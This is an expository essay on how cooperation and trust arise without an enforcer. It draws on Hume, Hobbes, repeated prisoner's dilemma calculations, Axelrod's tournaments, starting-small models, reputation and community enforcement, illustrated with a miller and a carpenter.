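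In Hume's account, people invented promises for self-interested dealings like these, since friends can do each other favours without them. Someone who makes a promise accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails to keep it. Moral disapproval of promise-breaking develops later and strengthens the motive that self-interest already gives people to keep their word. Hobbes used a similar argument against the Foole, but his covenant-breaker risked losing the allies who kept him alive. Hume's farmer risks losing only next year's help, which Hume thought was enough to make him keep his promise.

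### How likely must another round be?

Game theorists turn Hume's argument into a calculation by letting two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma. After each round, they play another with probability δ. δ can also include impatience. If there is a 90 per cent chance of another round, but a player values a payoff in that round only half as much as the same payoff today, δ is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who keeps cooperating gets 4 in every round, which is worth

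4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 5 in this round but only 2 in each later one, which is worth

5 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 4 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + 2δ, which means

δ ≥ (5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 1/3.

A player who defects gains 1 point now but loses 2 points in every later round, so defecting no longer benefits them once the players expect at least half a further round on average. This condition is surprisingly weak, since it holds even when δ is 1/3 and the whole game lasts only one and a half rounds on average. The threat of defection in later rounds is also credible, because once both players expect it, neither would gain by cooperating alone.

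With the numbers used earlier, the carpenter in Kreps's trust game gets 10 each time he honours the bargain. If he keeps the flour and the miller never deals with him again, he gets 15 once and nothing afterwards. Honouring the bargain is at least as good for him when 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15, which gives the same threshold as before, δ ≥ 1/3. In a single trade the miller had to assume he would cheat, but when they trade repeatedly she can see that he has a reason not to.

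The loss of future cooperation works like a fine. A player who cheats a cooperator can expect to lose 2 points in later rounds when δ is 0.5, and 18 points when δ is 0.9. Hobbes required the punishment to be greater than the benefit of the breach. That benefit is 1 point here, so repetition provides a large enough punishment whenever δ is above 1/3. But a magistrate can fine every defector, whereas the loss of future cooperation hurts only someone who would otherwise have had it, so a player who expects the other to always defect loses nothing by defecting too.

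### What the folk theorem leaves open

Mutual cooperation is only one of many equilibria that repeated play can sustain. Under what game theorists call the folk theorem, almost any achievable pattern of average payoffs can be an equilibrium if players care enough about the future and can respond to each other's past moves. Each player must also get more than they could guarantee alone, which in the prisoner's dilemma above is 2 a round, from always defecting. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin published a well-known version of the theorem in 1986.

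Some of these equilibria are unfair, and hardly the kind of cooperation Hume had in mind. If the miller cooperates in every round while the carpenter cheats in every third one, the carpenter averages 4.33 points and the miller 2.67. When δ is 0.8 and the only alternative is permanent mutual defection, she does better by putting up with the cheating and he has no reason to stop, so they keep dealing with each other.

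Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however large δ is. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation without an enforcer is possible, not that it will happen. Which equilibrium people reach depends on what they expect of each other at the start. This seriously limits the repeated-interaction account. Since the theorem implies that life without a sovereign might or might not be a war, both Hobbes and his critics can use it.

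### When both players know which round is last

The calculation above assumes that another round is always possible. Suppose instead that the players know they will meet exactly 100 times. In round 100, their choices can't affect any later round, so both defect. In round 99, they expect defection in round 100 whatever they do, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

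A game with no fixed end and a δ of 0.99 also lasts 100 rounds on average, yet it can sustain cooperation throughout because the players never reach a round they know to be the last. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, recommends that people facing a single prisoner's dilemma divide it, where they can, into many small exchanges with an uncertain end. The miller could hand over one sack at a time as the carpenter finishes each part of the cart. But if both know which sack is the last, the carpenter has a reason to stop before he fits the final wheel.

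Backward induction is fragile because it requires each player to be sure that the other will reason correctly at every step, that the other is sure of the same thing, and so on. It also depends on the last round being a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, players who expect each other to cooperate have no reason to defect even in the final round, so the argument gives them no reason to defect earlier.

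### Axelrod's tournaments

The theory allows so many equilibria that it gives a player little guidance on what to do. To find out which strategies do well in practice, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments and published the results in the early 1980s. He recounts in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that he invited game theorists to submit programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points, and mutual defection earned each 1. A player who defected against a cooperator got 5, and the cooperator got 0.

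The first tournament drew 14 entries. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that cooperated at random half the time. Anatol Rapoport submitted the simplest program, tit for tat, which earned the highest average score. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Tit for tat won even though the entrants knew how long the matches would last, which should have favoured constant defection by backward induction.

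Axelrod announced the result and held a second tournament with 63 strategies, some from readers of computer hobbyist magazines, and tit for tat won again. This time he didn't tell the entrants how long the matches would be. Under the announced rules, each move had a 0.00346 chance of ending the game, so δ was about 0.997. That is well above the minimum δ that cooperation requires with his payoffs, which is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2.

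Axelrod attributed Tit for Tat's success to four properties. It never defects first, it retaliates at once when the other player defects, it resumes cooperating as soon as the other does, and it is simple enough for an opponent to understand. It can never finish a match ahead of its partner, because it defects only after the partner has. It won by scoring well with many different partners, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. Axelrod had expected patience to help and was surprised by how much quick retaliation did. Retaliation helps because an unanswered defection teaches the other player that defecting works.

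Tit for tat's win was the most likely result of Axelrod's second tournament, but different random numbers could easily have produced another winner. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate relative of tit for tat that came third in the original, won 31 per cent.

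The opponents also suited tit for tat. In the reruns, players cooperated in 75 per cent of moves on average. Knight and colleagues suggest this was because many entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first time and designed programs that resembled it or worked well with it. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed data from the first tournament and found that the strategy's success depended on the tournament's design, the payoffs and how the winner was chosen.

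In *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) tested a much wider range of conditions, running 45,686 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies. In tournaments like Axelrod's, with a fixed number of rounds and no errors, tit for tat typically finished about a third of the way down the table. In a separate set, where every round had some chance of ending the match, strategies that mostly defected took the top places once that chance reached about 10 per cent.

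A 10 per cent chance of ending means a δ of 0.9, well above the 1/2 that cooperation requires with these payoffs. The two results are compatible because the formula applies to two players who both cooperate conditionally, whereas a program in a mixed field also meets opponents that never cooperate and others that never retaliate. Against such a field, cooperation is worthwhile only if the game is likely to last much longer.

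### Errors and forgiveness

Axelrod's programs always made the moves their rules specified, but people make mistakes and misread what others have done. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and one of them defects by accident. The other copies the defection in the next round, just as the first returns to cooperating. They then take turns defecting, and each gets 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5 instead of 4. A second accident can leave both defecting until a third breaks the pattern.

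One remedy is to forgive some defections at random, a strategy game theorists call generous tit for tat. But a player who forgives too often invites exploitation. If she forgives each defection with probability g, a partner who always defects gets an average of 5g + 2(1 − g), or 2 + 3g, per round after the first. He would get 4 per round by cooperating, and 2 + 3g exceeds 4 only when g is above 2/3. So if the players expect a very long future, she can forgive up to two-thirds of defections without making it worthwhile for him to cheat.

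Another remedy is for players to repeat their last move if it had a good result and change it if it had a bad one, a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. After an accidental defection, the player who defected got 5, so he defects again, while his partner got 0 and switches to defection. Both now get 2, which counts as a bad result, so they return to cooperating two rounds after the accident. But against someone who always defects, a player using this strategy cooperates every other round and gets nothing each time he does.

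Even a small error rate changes which strategies do well. When Knight and colleagues gave every move in Axelrod's second tournament a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. Borufsen's program, which can break out of a cycle of retaliation, finished tenth. Knight and colleagues note that this test is a little unfair, since the entrants might have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the errors.

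Later designers also found stronger rivals. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, trained strategies by machine learning against more than 170 opponents, and every trained strategy won standard tournaments against that collection. When Knight and colleagues entered such strategies in a field of 272, the leaders cooperated with one another but took advantage of weak opponents. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes CAPRI, a rule that uses the last three rounds and can be stated in plain language, and reports that it overwhelmed other strategies in evolutionary simulations under many conditions. Still, no champion seems likely to last, since *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) concludes that nobody has yet found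 a single strategy that does well across diverse settings.

These findings weaken the case for tit for tat more than the case for reciprocity, because most of the successful strategies still respond to what the other player does. But how forgiving a player should be depends on how often errors happen and how many opponents would exploit forgiveness, so she needs some idea of whom she is dealing with.

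### Trust as a belief, and trust as less checking

On the betting view, the miller trusts the carpenter if she believes that he will keep delivering for as long as she does. Hume seems to have held a similar view, since he says that people perform their part once they see that everyone else has the same interest in keeping agreements. This shared interest justifies each person's belief that the others will perform, and that belief leads each person to perform too.

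This makes trust necessary but doesn't explain where the belief comes from. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objects that models that base trust on reputation presuppose a history of dealings and have difficulty explaining trust without one. He prefers to define trusting someone as giving them a task and not monitoring how they do it. In his model, workers are more likely to do what they agreed to do if their employer monitors them, so an employer who trusts them saves the cost of monitoring but takes a greater risk.

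Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, apply a similar idea to repeated games. The paper was motivated by people who use software such as a shop's sales chatbot and cannot easily tell whether it is serving them or the seller. Tit for tat requires a player to find out what the other did in every round. In most models this checking does not reduce the player's payoff, but in Han and colleagues' model it does.

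One simulation had 100 players who met in pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma for an average of 50 rounds. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the partner 2. Some players always cooperated and others always defected. Tit-for-tat players lost 0.25 points a round for checking on their partners and remembering the result. A fourth type, the trusting cooperators, played tit for tat until the partner's cooperative moves outnumbered the defections by three. After that they always cooperated and checked in only about one round in four, but returned to tit for tat if a check revealed a defection. A fifth type also played tit for tat until it reached the same margin, and then defected for good.

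Players tended to copy others who scored better and occasionally adopted a strategy at random. Han and colleagues measured how much of the time each strategy made up the whole population. Trusting cooperators were the most common type when each check took between 0 and about 0.3 points off a player's score. Tit for tat also did well when there was no deduction, but it declined quickly as the deduction grew. Trusting cooperators did better because they checked only one round in four, which reduces an average deduction of 0.25 points a round to about 0.06. When the deduction was much more than 0.3 points, unconditional defectors took over most of the time, though overall cooperation was still higher than in a population without the trust-based strategies.

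When pairs met for only 20 rounds on average, trust did best at moderate stakes. With tiny stakes, players could gain too little from cooperation to make checking worthwhile. With enormous stakes, players who built up a good record in order to betray it became by far the most common, because a short relationship could not make up for a few rounds of exploitation. In longer relationships, trust succeeded over a wider range of stakes.

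Trusters also had to keep checking. If a truster checks once every four rounds, a traitor gets away with about four defections before the truster notices. Checking less often saves money but gives traitors more time, so an intermediate rate works best. When checking was cheap but trusters rarely did it, adding trusters to the population reduced cooperation. Han and colleagues assumed that traitors knew exactly when their partners would relax, which made things harder for trusters, and that a check always revealed the truth, which made things easier.

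The order of events in this model closely fits the repeated-interaction account. Players first cooperate under observation, then build a record, and only then trust. Trust in turn makes further cooperation easier. But Han and colleagues programmed this order into the strategy, so their results show when trusting in this way would benefit players, not that people do it. The trusting cooperator also cooperates in the first round, before it has any evidence about its partner.

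### Does durability matter more than trust?

Axelrod concluded that "the foundation of cooperation is not really trust, but the durability of the relationship". The computer programs he studied had no attitudes towards one another, yet many of them cooperated for hundreds of moves. He also pointed to the Western Front in the First World War, where soldiers often avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. They were enemies under orders to fight, but the same small units faced each other for long periods, so either side could retaliate if the other broke the arrangement.

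Animals provide further support. Bateson (2000), in *The Biological Evolution of Cooperation and Trust*, remarks that anyone who thinks effective cooperation requires trust would have to argue that honey bees trust each other. He suggests that trust may have become necessary later in evolution, when animals could predict how others would respond. On this view, cooperation is older than trust, but people like the miller and the carpenter may still need trust to cooperate.

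A durable relationship also cannot sustain cooperation if people cannot tell what their partners have done. Suppose a cheat can defect for k rounds before his partner finds out. He gets 5 in each of those rounds and 2 afterwards, and the condition for cooperation becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/3. If discovery takes two rounds, δ must be at least 0.58, and if it takes five, at least 0.80. Axelrod likewise argues that arms control agreements can be stable only if each side can detect violations soon enough to respond. Even people who find out promptly can misread what happened. When the cart arrives late, the miller has to decide whether the carpenter is cheating her or has been ill, and if she wrongly suspects cheating, she may start a feud.

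Players also have to recognise each other, or a cheat can return as a stranger. A 2004 tournament showed how much recognition can matter. Glynatsi and Knight recount that a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognise one another and worked together to raise the score of one of them. Three of the team's programs took the top places, at the expense of the programs outside the group.

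The greatest difficulty for Axelrod's claim is that nobody can observe δ directly. The miller may have traded with the carpenter for twenty years, but if he has secretly decided to leave town after the next delivery, he has no future trade with her to lose. Even if he means to stay, he must also believe that she will go on trading with him. The future he expects keeps him honest, and she has to judge that expectation from what she knows of him, which is a judgement Hardin would call trust.

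## How does cooperation start when nobody yet has grounds for trust?

After a few years of trading, the miller and the carpenter can judge each other by past dealings. The repeated-interaction account is most open to challenge about their first meeting, when they have no past dealings to judge by.

### The trust threshold in repeated play

Suppose two strangers are about to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each must choose either to defect in every round or to cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. Each assigns probability p to the other choosing the second strategy.

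If the partner always defects, a conditional cooperator gets 0 in the first round instead of 2. After that both strategies bring 2 a round, so the loss L is 2 however long the game lasts. If the partner cooperates conditionally, the gain G is the difference between the two totals calculated earlier, 4/(1 − δ) for cooperating and 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ) for defecting:

G = (4 − 2δ)/(1 − δ) − 5 = (3δ − 1)/(1 − δ).

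Putting L and G into the rule p\* = L/(L + G) gives

p\* = 2(1 − δ)/(1 + δ).

| Continuation probability δ | Loss if the partner always defects | Gain if the partner cooperates conditionally | Trust threshold p\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 7 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 37 | 0.05 |

At a δ of 0.5, the threshold is 2/3, the same as in the one-off assurance game. If players have only these two strategies, any δ above 1/3 turns the repeated prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and raising δ further lowers the threshold for cooperating.

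But the threshold stays above zero as long as the game has any chance of ending. Two players who are each certain that the other will defect will both defect in every round, even when δ is 0.95, and each round will confirm their belief. Two families with a long feud behind them may not have even the 5 per cent confidence in each other that the threshold requires.

Two players who are both willing to return cooperation may never cooperate if each waits for the other to go first. If each avoids the risk of going first by defecting in the first round, and afterwards copies the other's previous move, both will defect in every round because neither ever sees any cooperation to return.

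### Gambetta on acting as if one trusted

Gambetta addressed this problem in *Can We Trust Trust?*, the closing chapter of a collection he edited in 1988. Axelrod had concluded that cooperation rests on durable relationships more than on trust. Gambetta objected that people could not play tit for tat without some predisposition to trust. A game with no history needs a cooperative opening move, and someone who distrusts everyone unconditionally will never make one. Axelrod's programs avoided the difficulty because their programmers had written the opening move into them.

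Gambetta argues for making that move because a person who trusts wrongly soon finds out, while a person who distrusts wrongly may never find out. Distrust keeps her from the dealings that would correct it. It can also make her behave so coldly that others treat her as badly as she expected. Toshio Yamagishi, in a chapter that Cook summarises, similarly suggests that people in distrustful societies keep to closed circles and get little practice in telling good risks from bad ones.

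Gambetta recommends acting as if one trusted the other person, at least until one knows enough to form a firmer belief, and risking no more than one can bear to lose. In a passage that Allegra Lab's *Trust: A Pragmatics of Social Life* quotes, he proposes that trusting someone can bring about the behavior that seems necessary before one can trust them. On this view, willingness to try comes first, cooperation follows if the other person responds, and settled trust comes last.

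The advice is sound for people who underestimate others, but it doesn't remove the threshold. The calculation above already includes what a player learns from the first round, since a conditional cooperator stops after a single loss. If δ is 0.8 and the miller has good reason to put p at 10 per cent, she will lose more on average than she gains by acting as if she trusted. Gambetta's asymmetry also depends on people surviving their first misplaced trust, and a stranger might kill Hobbes's moderates before they learned he was dangerous.

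Axelrod gave a different answer, which doesn't require anyone to believe anything. If a few newcomers who cooperate conditionally join a population of constant defectors, they do better than the defectors once about 5 per cent of their dealings are with one another, given the payoffs used here and a δ of 0.95. Cooperation can then spread, either because other players copy the newcomers or because the newcomers leave more offspring. Cooperation can therefore come before trust among organisms that vary at random. But a miller deciding whether to hand over her flour doesn't choose at random, so she still needs a reason to cooperate.

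### Starting with small stakes

The miller could risk less. Suppose she thinks the carpenter may be patient, with a δ of 0.8, or impatient, with a δ of 0.2. With the payoffs of Kreps's trust game, honouring every bargain is worth 50 to a patient carpenter, so he delivers. It is worth only 12.5 to an impatient one, who would rather cheat once for 15 and lose her custom.

If the miller's δ is also 0.8, trading at full size from the start loses her 5 if the carpenter is impatient and gains her 50 if he is patient. She should do it only if she thinks the chance that he is patient is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Suppose she instead starts with a tenth of the full trade and makes each trade 50 per cent larger than the one before, reaching full size at the seventh. She then loses only 0.5 if an impatient carpenter cheats at once, and her threshold falls to about 2 per cent.

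But on this cautious schedule, a partnership with a patient carpenter is worth only 23 to her, less than half of what it would be worth at full size. If she thinks there is more than about a 14 per cent chance that he is patient, she does better to start with the full trade and accept the larger risk.

Small stakes also help only if the impatient carpenter reveals himself by cheating while they are small. He can get 1.5 by cheating in the first trade. If he honours it and cheats in the second, which is 1.5 times as large, he expects 1 + 0.2 × 2.25, or 1.45, so he cheats at once. If she doubled the trade each time, waiting would bring him 1 + 0.2 × 3, or 1.6. He would then honour every trade until they stopped growing, and cheat her in a full-size one.

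The slow schedule has a further weakness. Once the carpenter has honoured the first small trade, the miller knows he is patient, and both would gain by moving to full-size trades immediately. But an impatient carpenter who expected her to do that would honour the first trade too, then cheat on a larger one. The slow schedule therefore screens out cheats only if the miller can be relied on to keep to it even after it seems pointless.

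In *Starting Small and Commitment*, the economist Joel Watson (1999) developed a general theory of starting small, in which partners who are unsure of each other's type jointly set the stakes of their relationship over time. He found that in the most efficient equilibria they generally start small, and the good and bad types separate quickly. He also found that two good types can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at first. Similarly, the miller in the example above can always make the first trade smaller, which moves her threshold closer to zero, though it never reaches zero. In *Starting small and renegotiation*, Watson (1999) found that a strong condition on renegotiation also selects an equilibrium in which partners start small, but the types separate less quickly.

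Countries also seem to start small. The summary of Watson's research grant on Grantome gives the example of treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals, which countries usually conclude in phases because one huge agreement would be disastrous for a country that complied while the other cheated. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models firms that place a trial order with a supplier in a developing country before committing to a large project. These firms are unsure whether the supplier can do the work, so the trial order tests competence as much as honesty.

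Insurance is another way to risk less. Carol Heimer, in a chapter that Cook summarises, treats insurance as a device of distrust that can still help trust develop, because people whose losses are limited can risk trying someone out. If an insurer repaid 4 of the 5 points that the miller could lose, her threshold at full size would fall from 9 per cent to about 2 per cent, before counting the premium, though she would have to trust the insurer.

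When stakes rise with good conduct, trust and cooperation rise together, because each honoured trade makes the miller more confident and therefore willing to make a larger one. The method fails against a cheat who can wait. A carpenter who plans to leave town after one very large order has good reason to fill the small ones on time. In Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), an enemy behaves like a friend long enough to be believed, then exploits that belief when enough is at stake. The traitors in Han and colleagues' simulations prospered in the same way. Real partners also don't divide into just patient and impatient ones, and Hua and Watson's *Starting small in project choice* (2022) extended the theory to a continuum of types.

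### A small chance that the partner is a reciprocator

Two selfish players who know which round is the last will never cooperate if each is certain that the other is selfish and reasons correctly. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) asked what happens if one player slightly doubts that the other is selfish. Suppose the miller thinks there is a small probability q that the carpenter is a reciprocator who can only play tit for tat. Otherwise, the carpenter is selfish and will do whatever benefits him most.

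If a selfish carpenter departs from tit for tat, he reveals that he is selfish. Backward induction then applies, and both players defect for the rest of the game. As long as he imitates tit for tat, the miller must allow for the possibility that he is a reciprocator. With n rounds to go, if she cooperates until he defects, she can expect at least 2qn − 2 points more than from constant mutual defection, because she gains 2 points a round if he is a reciprocator and loses at most 2 points in total if he is not. When n is large, this is worthwhile even if q is tiny. The selfish carpenter therefore benefits from keeping her unsure whether he is selfish, so he cooperates.

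Kreps and colleagues proved that, with the payoffs used here, he never departs from tit for tat while more than 7/q + 2 rounds remain. If q is 10 per cent, that threshold is 72 rounds. In every equilibrium that neither player could improve on without hurting the other, nobody defects while more than 73 rounds remain, so in a game of 1,000 rounds they cooperate in at least the first 927. If q is only 1 per cent, cooperation is guaranteed only in the first 297. These figures understate how much cooperation there would be. Even when q is 1, the formula allows for defection in any of the last ten rounds, although a player who is certain of facing tit for tat should defect only in the final one.

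The doubt can also be about what the other person knows. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which the carpenter is selfish and the miller almost certainly knows it, but he isn't sure that she does. He keeps imitating tit for tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she pretends to be deceived because the pretence benefits her too. Cooperation breaks down only when his selfishness is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

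Whether trust comes first here depends on what trust is. While the end is far off, the miller is virtually certain that the carpenter will cooperate in the next round, which is all the trust that the betting view requires. But her estimate that he is a real reciprocator doesn't rise above q in these rounds, because a selfish carpenter and a sincere one behave identically. Even after a hundred good deliveries, she can't tell which he is. This is a problem for the claim that trust grows from a record of cooperation, since his record sustains her confidence in his next move without improving her opinion of him.

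The argument of Kreps and colleagues depends heavily on what a player suspects about her partner. A tit-for-tat partner cooperates in the first round whatever he expects, so allowing for such a partner already assumes the move that needed explaining. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that other small suspicions about a partner's type can sustain almost any pattern of play, including much less friendly ones. Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* tries to explain the uncertainty about types with an evolutionary model instead of assuming it. A slight doubt about the number of rounds can also permit cooperation, according to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, but cooperation is again only one of many possible results. Andreoni and Miller's laboratory study, *Rational Cooperation in the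 Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the model of Kreps and colleagues predicted behaviour well.

### Uncertainty about which game is being played

The miller might instead suspect that the carpenter prefers an honest trade to a successful theft. Kreps and colleagues examined this possibility in a second model, in which each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation more than exploiting a cooperator. Cooperation until the last few rounds is again an equilibrium, but only if both players have this doubt about each other. Constant defection is now an equilibrium too. Kreps and colleagues call this "boot-strapping" cooperation. Each player cooperates only if she expects the other to, so some trust has to be there at the start.

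In *Trust Out of Distrust*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2002) bases her argument on similar uncertainty while keeping Hobbes's bleak view of human nature. She separates hard distrust, where people face a prisoner's dilemma, from soft distrust, where they face an assurance game. Hobbes's description of people fits either. She argues that trust has a chance as long as the players don't know which game they are in, and that nobody has to show that the assurance game is more likely.

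Ullmann-Margalit's claim holds for some payoffs and fails for others. Suppose two players with the common payoffs play once, and both think the game is soft with probability r. Exploiting a cooperator brings 5 − 2r on average and cooperating brings 4, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if r is at least 1/2. Even then trust is possible without necessarily being likely, since at an r of 3/4 each player must still be more than 80 per cent sure that the other will cooperate before cooperating is the better choice. If exploitation in the soft game brought only 1 point instead of 3, an r of 1/4 would be enough for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium.

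In *Trust, Distrust, and in Between*, Ullmann-Margalit (2001) doubts that people with no evidence either way should presume distrust. Her argument is more persuasive against Hobbes's assumption that distrust is the natural starting point. If the miller may be in an assurance game, treating the carpenter as an enemy could destroy a trade that both wanted. Trust still comes before cooperation on this account, but as a presumption that she is ready to give up.

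### Trust that gives people a reason to deserve it

So far the carpenter's character has been fixed before the miller decides, but the philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *The Cunning of Trust* (1995) that her decision can affect how he behaves. Most people want others to think well of them. When the miller openly relies on the carpenter, she shows him and anyone watching that she thinks he is trustworthy, and he can keep that good opinion only by delivering. Origgi likewise holds, in *On the Duty to Trust and the Duty to be Trustful*, that being trusted puts people under pressure to honour the trust, partly through shame.

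This mechanism works even if the two never meet again. In the single trust game, the carpenter gains 5 by cheating, so he delivers if the miller's good opinion is worth more than 5 to him. If she thinks that more than a third of strangers would respond this way, she should hand over the flour, even though she knows nothing about this carpenter. Trust comes first here and helps to cause the cooperation that justifies it, but it still depends on the miller's belief about people in general.

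Pettit called trust cunning because the mechanism works best when nobody mentions it. If the miller announces that she is trusting the carpenter so that he will feel obliged to deliver, he can no longer take her trust as a compliment. The effect is also weak when the gain from cheating is large, or when the cheat will never again see the people whose good opinion he loses, so a confidence trickster can hear many people say they believe in him and still cheat them.

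### Signals of trustworthiness

An honest carpenter can also try to prove himself before the first trade, but a dishonest one will say the same things. Michael Bacharach and Gambetta, in a chapter that Cook summarises, call this the secondary problem of trust. The primary problem is whether the miller can trust the carpenter to build the cart, and the secondary one is whether she can trust the signs that he is trustworthy.

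A signal is reliable if it costs a cheat more than he could gain by cheating, but costs an honest person less than the relationship is worth. With the numbers used above, a carpenter who means to steal the flour can gain 15 and a patient carpenter can expect 50, so a signal that costs between 15 and 50 separates them. A patient carpenter who spends 20 on an unsellable workshop next to the mill still expects to come out 30 ahead, whereas a thief would lose 5. If the workshop could be resold for 10, a thief who left with the flour would make a profit of 5, so the workshop would not show that its owner was patient.

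When this works, trust comes before cooperation, because the miller has evidence that doesn't depend on any earlier dealings. But the carpenter has used 20 of his 50 points to provide that evidence, and an honest carpenter with no savings cannot provide it at all. The miller must also know roughly what the workshop cost and what a thief could get for it.

People more often rely on signs of identity that are easier to show, such as a shared clan or home town, which they associate with trustworthiness. These signs work only while they are hard for impostors to copy. For example, an impostor can learn the name of a village more easily than he can find people there who will vouch for him as a relative.

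Heimer's chapter, again as Cook summarises it, describes people who faced this problem and could not turn to the courts. In the United States before 1973, when abortion was widely illegal, an underground organisation called Jane referred women to physicians who would perform abortions. Many unqualified practitioners offered the same service, so a practitioner's own claim to be competent was weak evidence. Jane's members asked the women afterwards how the physician had treated them, and used the answers to decide whom to recommend. A woman who went to a physician new to the organisation had no such reports to rely on.

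## Does reputation still work when partners keep changing?

A miller who sells at a large market may deal with a different carpenter every week and never see most of them again. If one cheats her and doesn't come back, she can't punish him by refusing to trade with him again, so other people have to punish him. Hume allowed for this when he wrote that a man returns a service to stay on good terms "with me or with others". But he didn't explain how the others would learn what the man had done, or why they would act on it.

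### When nobody can identify the cheat

Suppose people meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma, and nobody can recognise a partner or find out what that partner did before. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that cooperation can survive if each player cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone. Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, call this the contagious strategy. A player who defects turns his partner into a defector, she does the same to her next partners, and eventually his own later partners defect against him.

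In a community of four with the payoffs used here, a player who cheats gets 5 in the first round. In the second, he has a one-in-three chance of meeting his victim again and getting 2. Otherwise he gets 5 from someone who still cooperates, while his first victim defects against the fourth player, and after that all four defect. Taking these possibilities together, he does better to cooperate if δ is at least 0.54, compared with 1/3 when he has a single fixed partner.

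Punishment takes longer to reach a cheat in a larger community. Duffy and Xie calculated how defection spreads among 12 people when the discount factor, δ, is 0.9. With later rounds discounted accordingly, the cheat still finds a cooperative partner about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if he had one fixed partner. He averages about 2.9 points a round, which is still less than the 4 that cooperators get. But as the population grows, cooperation becomes harder to sustain in this way, and in the limit it is impossible.

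The victim must also be willing to defect against later partners. She may prefer to accept her loss and go on cooperating, because each new defector she creates brings the general collapse of cooperation closer. She will defect only if it saves her enough straight away. Defecting does save her enough in the community of four, but it may not with other payoffs.

Duffy and Xie found that patient players can cooperate more easily when they meet in larger groups while the population stays the same size, because more people see each defection. In their laboratory experiment with populations of 12, people cooperated more in groups of six than in pairs.

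The contagious strategy punishes mostly innocent people, and a single mistake can set it off. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed that cooperation can still withstand a small amount of noise and remain nearly efficient, and that the players don't have to be extremely patient. But even one person who always defects will keep setting off new contagion. Under this strategy, the miller doesn't trust any particular carpenter. She expects whoever comes next to cooperate because cooperation hasn't yet broken down.

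### Boycotting known cheats

People can aim punishment better if they know who has cheated. Kandori's second result is that a community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members if each member carries a label that changes with their conduct according to fixed rules. The label could be a reputation, a membership or a licence.

In *Covenants and reputations*, Vanderschraaf (2007) used this idea to test Hobbes's reply to the Foole and Hume's claims about promise-breakers. In his Covenant Game, each player can perform, double-cross or refuse to deal. If both perform, each gets 1. A player who double-crosses a performer gets 1 + g, and the victim loses more than if both had double-crossed. If either refuses, both get 0.

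The option to refuse matters because Hobbes and Hume expected people to shun a cheat rather than cheat him in return. It also makes conduct easier to judge. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, an onlooker who sees a player defect can't tell whether that player is cheating an honest partner or punishing a dishonest one. In the Covenant Game, people punish only by refusing, so the onlooker can tell that anyone who double-crosses a partner has committed an offence.

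Vanderschraaf's Humean strategy is to perform with innocent partners and refuse to deal with guilty ones. A player becomes guilty by failing to perform with an innocent partner. Dealing with a guilty partner also makes a player guilty, even if the deal goes well, so nobody can profit by breaking the boycott.

Suppose everyone always knows who is guilty, and each player has a chance x of finding a partner in any round. An honest player earns x a round on average, worth x/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat gets 1 + g once and nothing afterwards. Honesty is therefore at least as good whenever

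δ ≥ (1 + g − x)/(1 + g).

If g is 1 and players have a partner in every round, δ needs to be only 1/2. The condition doesn't include the chance of meeting the same partner again. A carpenter who will never see this miller again still has a reason to build her cart, because the next miller will know if he didn't.

Vanderschraaf then supposed that the community hears of an offence only with probability q. The condition becomes

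δ ≥ (1 + g − x)/(1 + g − x + qx).

With g at 1, it gives the following minimum values of δ.

| Chance that the community hears of an offence | Partner in every round | Partner in half of all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0% | No value is enough | No value is enough |

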